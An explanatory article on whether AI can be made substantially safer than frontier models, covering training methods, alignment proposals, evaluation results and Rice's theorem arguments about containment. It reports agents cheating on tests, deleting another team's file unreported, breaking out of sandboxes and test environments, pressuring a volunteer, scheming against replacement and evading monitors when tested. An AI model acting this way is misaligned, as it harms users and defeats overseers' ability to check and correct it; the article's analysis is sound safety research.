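# Can AI be built on substantially safer designs than today's frontier systems?

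## What would make one AI design safer than another?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build frontier models use roughly the same method. They train a very large neural network to imitate human text, then reward it for getting results. Some researchers see a danger in this method itself and have proposed others that they hope would produce AI that is about as capable and much safer. Whether they are right depends partly on what "safer" means, and people use the word in several ways.

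### How a frontier model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that during training an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that it does slightly better next time. Most leading models use a network layout called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the current word. These networks are very large. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

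Pretraining is the first stage of training. It takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Few developers publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for a family of open models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it machine-generated, and then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

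The next stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of the model, for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sealed-off computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the training algorithm changed the weights to favour what had succeeded. The team then merged the five copies into one model. For other models, the reward often comes from people, who say which of several answers they prefer. Much of the argument about safer designs depends on the difference between pretraining, which grades a model's predictions against existing text, and reinforcement learning, which grades the model on what happened after it acted.

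Finally, developers put software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. If developers also give a model a memory, a browser and a program that feeds the result of each step back in, they have an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome. The extra software is called scaffolding. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* notes that by mid-2026 evaluators were judging the flagship models mainly on long agent tasks and much less on exam questions.

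### Four meanings of "architecture"

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the structure of an AI's network. In arguments about safety, the word can also mean the training objective, the form of the training data, or the system around the network. "Design" is a better word for everything developers decide before anyone uses the system.

Changing one of these doesn't necessarily change the others. The K2 Team altered the attention mechanism in one of its models and nearly matched a conventional network while using a seventh as many parameters for each token. That changed the model's structure but has no obvious bearing on what the model will try to do. Other people also start with structure for a very different reason, which is to make a network's inner workings readable.

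*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that keeps a neural network at its core but changes the training objective and data and adds a guardrail. The network learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the evidence, and training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. The training data record who made a claim and when. Where an ordinary model would read "this drug is safe", this one would get a record that a certain company claimed on a certain date that the drug is safe, which is evidence about the company as well as the drug. The guardrail estimates the harm a proposed output would do and blocks the output if the estimate is above a set threshold.

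*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) focuses mostly on the system around the AI. It proposes an explicit model of how the AI's actions change the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Objections to transformers would leave this plan mostly intact, as would objections to reinforcement learning if the verifier could still check the AI.

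### Harm that nobody asked for

Misalignment means that an AI pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so a perfect training score could not show which goal the agent had learned.

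Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a programming agent that is rewarded when software passes all its tests can earn the reward by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the software. Using human judges doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that the report describes, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right without making the systems any better at answering correctly.

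An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any aim, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an example from co-author Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if it is switched off. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct and it has no preference in itself between running and not running.

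The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but harmless. People worry about a far more capable agent with a wrong aim and an instrumental reason to resist correction. Bengio and colleagues treat such instrumental goals as a near-universal result of optimising for outcomes. That claim is theoretical, and experts disagree sharply about what such goals would lead to. The international report records that some find human extinction plausible, while others think limited capabilities or monitoring will prevent it.

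Misuse is a different problem from misalignment, because an AI that helps a user with a cyberattack may be doing exactly what the user intended. Closer obedience to users would make misuse worse. The two problems overlap somewhat, since a user who talks a model out of its safety training is also exploiting a failure of alignment. Most of the designs under discussion do little about misuse. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their safety argument, along with honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they accept that someone could build an agent around their predictor. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach might in principle prevent more misuse, because a rule about acceptable outcomes can apply no matter who gives the order. Someone would still have to write the rule and stop people from running the AI without it.

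### Three measures of "substantially safer"

The obvious measure of safety is the probability of catastrophe. Engineers have greatly reduced the risk of bridge collapse. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges collapsed often enough for people to count the failures, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Any probability of one is therefore an estimate, and the basis for that estimate matters a great deal.

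A second measure is the strength of the evidence that a design is safe. Tests are the weakest kind. Red-teamers, experts who attack a model on purpose, can find failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its precautions within a day.

Statistics can help put a limit on how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a million miles is weak evidence for this, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Independent safeguards help much faster, because if two detectors each miss one danger in a thousand, and their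 misses are unrelated, both miss only one in a million. These figures all assume that the future resembles the test, but other drivers may change how they behave around self-driving cars, and an AI that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

A proof of safety can cover every case, including ones nobody has tried. But it holds only for a particular description of the world and definition of harm, and either may be wrong.

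The third measure is the range of risks that a design covers. An example with invented numbers shows how much the three measures can differ. It compares an agent that its developers test and monitor heavily with a predictor that comes with a proof about its own behaviour but that anyone may download and use as they like. The example assumes that misalignment and misuse are independent routes to catastrophe.

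| | Monitored agent | Predictor with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through misalignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe through misuse | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by either route | about 3% | about 5.1% |
| Evidence about misalignment | tests | proof, under stated assumptions |

The predictor is twenty times safer than the agent against misalignment and has better evidence behind it, but it is more dangerous to release. If it were protected against misuse as well as the agent is, its total risk would fall to about 1.1%, well below the agent's. But if there is a one in ten chance that the proof's assumptions are false, and the risk of misalignment is 20% when they are, the predictor's risk from misalignment becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and it is no longer safer than the agent on that measure. A claim that a design is "safer" is hard to assess until its author says which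 row of the table it concerns and how much trust the assumptions deserve.

### The example of cryptography

A system is safe by design if its builders specify its safety properties in advance and those properties follow from how they built it, not only from tests afterwards. People who want this for AI often point to cryptography, as does RESI, a new research institute with two cryptographers among its founders. Encryption used to be ad hoc. Someone invented a cipher, someone else broke it, and the inventor patched it. The modern field began when researchers defined "secure" to mean, roughly, that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns nothing useful from an encrypted message. They then built schemes and proved that anyone who could break them could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring huge numbers, that experts believed was too hard to solve in practice. A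 proof like that also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It still depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, but that assumption is stated openly.

On this view, AI safety is where cryptography was when people were still patching ciphers, before they could base security proofs on assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that provable defences need a precise security assumption, and that it is unclear what that assumption could be for AI agents. "This action harms nobody", for example, is much less precise than "this number is hard to factor".

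On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were mathematical weaknesses found in tests of unreleased models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

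The comparison with cryptography still holds, but it supports a more modest claim. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) observes that cryptography's definitions of security already cover attackers who use AI, but that the underlying problems may not be as hard as people assumed. When such an assumption fails, engineers can keep the definition and move to a scheme that rests on a different problem, which is much better than patching a broken cipher. Still, decades of failed attacks had not shown that the flaws were absent. A guarantee about superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would also rest on assumptions, and the system it covers might be better than anyone at finding where they fail.

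### The alignment tax

Making an AI system aligned can also take more money, developer time and computing power than building an unaligned one, and can make the system perform worse. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* counts all of these as part of the tax. A guardrail, for example, uses computing power for every check and makes the system less useful whenever it blocks a harmless answer.

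The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the point where making the system safe destroys all its usefulness and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Most people expect it to fall somewhere in between, where a design can be safer on all three measures and still lose out to a cheaper rival. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. Companies and governments can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can lower it, either by making existing methods easier to align or by advancing methods that are already easier to align. Work on new designs mostly aims to lower the tax.

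## How safe are today's frontier designs, and can they be repaired as they are?

A new design has to improve on the frontier models people would otherwise use, and those models changed a lot during 2026. In one of Anthropic's tests, its newest model misbehaved less than a tenth as often as a model from earlier in the year. After a run of incidents that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to work on safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

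### How often current models misbehave

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards. Its reward-hacking test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent fails if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

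InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five repeats of 25 scenarios come to 125 runs, or more if some scenarios had several variants, so 0.8% may mean that Astra cheated only once. Its lead over the Claude models could easily be luck, but its lead over Gemini is too large for that.

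Anthropic runs a narrower test of its own. It deliberately weakens a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and counts how often a model placed inside uses credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

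The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking, but may attack only certain targets. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked tried to cheat on some runs. An AI monitor read the transcripts and probably missed some cases. One test contained an error that made it impossible to solve. The model taking it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but AISI believes the attempt could have worked against weaker security.

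Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning and 8.5% of the time when given a list of forbidden actions and threatened with automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when given a warning. Cheating also made the models look more capable than they were. Without a warning, they passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

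These figures come from situations chosen because they were likely to prompt cheating, so they don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The testers also defined cheating differently, so models from different tests can't be fairly ranked against each other. But cheating has also affected real systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

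METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, collects such cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase its traces from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if it had been in place.

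### Low risk, for now, because of limited ability

A model that cheats on a third of its tasks is a nuisance, but its cheating rate is a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic publishes its own estimate of that chance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

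Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably cannot do much harm in secret, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little damage. Anthropic thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour. If the misalignment shows only in certain situations, it argues, the expected harm is still low, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit it. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

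METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

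This reassurance weakens with every new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to loosen substantially within months.

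Showing that a model lacks an ability is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

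### Bengio's diagnosis

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who led the honest-predictor proposal, thinks the trouble comes from how companies train these models. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces it to both stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, so the patterns it picks up carry those goals along. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to reason before answering, to carry out tasks in the world, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The resulting system behaves as if it were still pursuing rewards after training has ended. Bengio adds that words like "seek" describe this pattern of behaviour and imply nothing about consciousness.

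Of the two halves of the diagnosis, reinforcement learning explains more. It accounts for cheating on tests almost by itself, because the score earned the reward and cheating raises the score. The coin-collecting agent in the video game learned a wrong goal without reading any human text. Flattery has a similar explanation, since raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Agents that work together towards a forbidden end may do so because their rewards overlap, which gives each a reason to communicate with the others.

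The cause of self-preservation is harder to identify. In some experiments, models have schemed to avoid being replaced by a newer version. Bengio's main explanation is that survival is an instrumental goal. But a model trained on thousands of human stories about characters who fight to survive might also continue such a story when a test sets up a similar scene. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that test. Researchers could begin to tell them apart by testing one model before and after reinforcement learning, or by testing a model pretrained without such stories.

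Other cases seem to need both reward and imitation to explain them. Anthropic (2026), in its summer study of misbehaving agents, recalls an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a piece of free software, in order to get the decision reversed. The agent's task was to get the change accepted, which gave it a reason to apply pressure, but public shaming is a human tactic that it most likely learned from human text. Anthropic also found in August 2026, according to InternetUA, that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Reward explains the original cheating better than it explains the spread to other misbehavior. Imitation may help explain the spread, since in human writing people who cheat in one matter often lie in others.

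Some misbehaviour may involve no unwanted goal. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models often said the forbidden action was permitted, and AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

Bengio also predicts that such behaviour could grow more severe as models become more capable. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, which is evidence against a simple version of the diagnosis, in which better optimisers always cheat more. The finding doesn't contradict Bengio's prediction about severity, because a more capable model that cheats at the same rate can do more damage each time and may be harder to catch.

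If unwanted goals come from rewarding the wrong outcomes, developers can choose better rewards and keep the rest of the design. Bengio thinks these goals come from rewarding outcomes at all, in which case better rewards will only postpone the problem. His alternative is the honest predictor, which he calls Scientist AI.

### The case for repair

The best evidence for the first view is how widely the results vary. All the models in Gray Swan's test were made by the same general method, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Google's models alone ranged from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The sandbox rates of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which come from the same company and series, differ by a factor of twelve. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats.

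The models in this comparison differ in size, data and network structure as well as in how their developers rewarded them, and nobody outside the companies knows which difference mattered. Still, the comparison shows that the general method, whatever its flaws, does not force a model to cheat half the time. A critic who wants to replace the method has to argue from something other than today's cheating rates.

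Defenders of current designs also draw the opposite conclusion from Bengio about the effect of human text. In 2019, leading researchers, including Bengio, were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of the period, had learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how pretraining changed this. A model trained on a large share of human writing already has a working grasp of "helpful" and "harmful", so developers can give it written principles and expect it to make sense of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, says that such models understand human values "fairly innately". A model could still understand values without acting on them, as a good confidence trickster does, but alignment training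 no longer has to teach that understanding from scratch.

Much of the older fear about AI was based on the assumption that people would have to align a superintelligence correctly on the first attempt. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue because a new model needs enormous capital, it improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. On this view, no single model should suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, so developers can fail many times, survive, and learn from the failures.

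They have also become better at learning from them. Researchers now build "model organisms", models with a deliberately induced fault, named after the simple species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study. Because they know what the fault is, they can measure whether a proposed fix works. Others use weaker, more trustworthy models to watch stronger ones, a form of "scalable oversight". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic versions had worked better than he expected, though less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped.

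Some researchers have changed their minds considerably. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about using AI to oversee AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on which Dalrymple was lead author, is one of the main proposals for a different approach.

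An estimate like Dalrymple's is a considered judgement that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions, and it predates the summer's incidents. Even a 5% chance of human extinction would be reason enough for most people to look for a better design. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the coffee-robot example, said in December 2025 that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies will not build it without regulation.

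### Models that suspect a test

Repairing a design step by step requires a reliable way to tell whether each step worked. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic removed most of the fault, or, at least in part, that the newer model behaves well when it suspects it is being watched. The sandbox figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

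Training can make a safety score misleading even if the model never detects that it is being tested. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. That would be a form of reward hacking, with the developers' own safety score as the reward.

The obvious remedy is to watch models more closely, but the results are mixed. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything forbidden, they did not reliably admit it, and they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works did not solve the problem either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on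 an earlier OpenAI model, warns about a model that attempts misconduct less often but hides it better. It reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests. A low measured rate of misconduct is less reassuring if the remaining cases are the ones that monitors miss.

The improvement is still at least partly real. METR's incident collection is evidence that agents had not yet learned to defeat monitoring in practice, and a model that cheats less whenever it might be in a test is at least safer in those situations. But developers can repair a model by trial and error only if they can see its errors.

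### Irving's phase shift

Leike himself says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models are not yet superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are far beyond human ability. The optimists and their critics therefore agree that the difficulty lies in systems smarter than people, but they disagree about how much they can infer about it from today's success.

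Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who co-founded the research organisation Resolution, thinks the behaviour of today's models is rather weak evidence of how safe superintelligent ones would be. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, he said the leading companies plan to train models to have a generally good character, use models to help supervise one another, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work. But he expects a "phase shift" when models pass from human level to superintelligence, and all the companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. So far, people (with help from weaker models) have usually been able to judge whether a model has done well. After the shift they would often be unable to, and the training signal would become unreliable.

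Irving's distrust comes partly from working, around 2022, on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it would also readily write horrible racist verse. Its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task, and the usual cure was to notice the failure and change the data or the algorithm. That is easy with a chatbot like Sparrow but may not be with a superintelligence. Irving sees an asymmetry here between capability and safety, because developers can notice a weak model and try again, but may not get another attempt if they produce a dangerous one.

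Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this at OpenAI in about 2018. Irving recalls Amodei arguing that a model trained on enough good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks the companies rely on this too much. Amodei has since written that problems seem especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do so much more, including hide its actions. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

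Garriga-Alonso's point about smooth progress is the natural reply to Irving, and it answers the fear of a sudden leap better than the fear of a phase shift, which could happen even if progress is smooth. Abilities could rise by small, regular steps until one takes a model past what its overseers can check, and the developers might see nothing unusual in their results at the time. But nobody has shown that such a point exists, or that oversight would fail all at once rather than slowly enough for people to respond. Irving claims that the companies lack a strong argument either way.

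The same objection applies to new designs. A predictor or guardrail that has worked well on today's problems has also been tested only below human level, and usually much less thoroughly than a commercial model with millions of users. A new design avoids the problem of the phase shift only if the reason it is safe still holds when people can no longer judge its answers for themselves.

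## Does anything rule out an AI that is both very capable and safe?

Some researchers argue that no design can stay safe once an AI is far more capable than the people in charge of it. If they are right, looking for a better design is a waste of time. The best-known argument starts with a computer science theorem about the limits of what anyone can find out about a program. Other arguments are that a capable AI will end up with dangerous goals whatever its designers intend, or that an AI without goals will be too weak to compete.

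### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never printing a password. This applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no perfect procedure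 exists.

A perfect test for harmful programs cannot exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether some program T ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if T stops, so testing it for harm would show whether T stops. A similar argument works for every other property that the theorem covers.

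Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this proof to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They define containment as having a procedure that stops a superintelligence whenever it would harm humans and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, would take the state of the world as its input, and could do at least one harmful thing. The procedure would then need the perfect harm test, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

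The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that people can never fully control advanced AI and can hope only for "Safer AI". He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he thinks that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when extinction is possible. In an earlier paper, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he lists Rice's theorem among several obstacles to verifying software, but he worries mainly about a regress. Somebody has to check the program that checks the AI, then check that checker, and so on. Each layer makes an error less likely but can't rule it out, and the last layer is usually a person, whose workings nobody can verify.

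Yampolskiy also argues informally, using the example of a passenger who shouts "Please stop the car!" in a self-driving car. The car could brake in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger wants a restroom and drive to one. A car that acted only on its own judgement might take the passenger to the gym for exercise. The more the car uses its own judgement, the less control the passenger has, but a passenger with full control may give foolish or malicious orders. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. They cannot have both perfectly, but a car that pulls over at the first safe place provides a good deal of each.

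### Judging every program versus building one

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that could correctly judge the safety of every possible program. It doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe, and developers can choose which program to build.

A small programming language shows the difference. Its only kind of loop is "repeat this *n* times", where the program has to fix *n* before the loop starts. Every program in this language halts. A single instruction, such as adding 1 to a number, halts, and programmers can build larger programs only by running halting programs one after another or repeating them a fixed number of times, which also halts. Nobody has to inspect the programs one by one. The language cannot express every possible computation. For example, nobody can use it to write a program that can run any other program in the language. But it can express nearly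 any calculation that people need in practice.

Even without such restrictions, people can often settle hard cases one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. The number of "states" in a machine sets the size of its table. In 2021, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that settles these cases. The proof, checked with a program called Coq, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts when it starts on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody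 would ever prove this.

Contributors to the project did this by writing many specialised checkers, each good at recognising a particular kind of endless behaviour, rather than a universal test. Each checker can return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and an "unknown" leaves the machine for another method (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). The checkers used in the final proof could not decide thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

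Larger machines quickly become much harder to analyze. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody has settled that conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. No proof from the standard axioms of mathematics can settle whether a particular 748-state machine halts, assuming those axioms are consistent. A frontier model is vastly bigger than either machine, but size alone does not make a program unpredictable. Every program in the "repeat *n* times" language halts, however long it is. The busy-beaver researchers had to deal with every five-state machine, including the most awkward ones, whereas people who build an AI can avoid designs that are hard to analyze.

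### Safe programs that fail the check

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides from the code whether each may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, running the program will eventually reveal any violation, but no system of checkable evidence can certify every safe program. For example, one program that looks safe searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one, so proving the program safe would mean proving the conjecture.

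A time limit removes the impossibility, because the gatekeeper then only has to determine what a program does in, say, its first million steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend almost the whole limit on some programs, so it can be too slow to be useful. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle also found that this slowdown comes from programs built to cause it and rarely from typical ones. That is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary software, because a superintelligence might be very good at building such programs.

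However, a gatekeeper can be designed to err only on the side of caution. If it admits only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, an adversary can get it to reject safe programs but not to accept a harmful one, assuming that the definition of harm is right and the proof checker has no bugs. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this design, because it requires the procedure to let through every harmless program. Such a gatekeeper can still be perfectly safe, and the harmless programs it blocks are part of the alignment tax.

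Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think such restrictions cannot work for a superintelligence, because it would have to take in the state of the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that the practical result could be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That would rule out perfect safety, but a system with such a small error rate would still be substantially safer than today's.

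The proof also assumes that someone has precisely defined harm and can work out how a program's output will affect people. Nobody has done either, for reasons other than the halting problem, and this may be the harder problem.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan, writing in Scientific American, calls alignment "a fool's errand" because a language model can behave in too many ways. Chess already has far too many possible games for anyone to examine, and a language model can do far more than play chess. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a weaker one against proofs, which can cover cases nobody has checked. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair.

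### Networks that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build safety into an AI's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They would start with a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method could produce infinitely many different systems.

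Ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers already have the useful property that they always halt, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 125-character input, at eight bits per character, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

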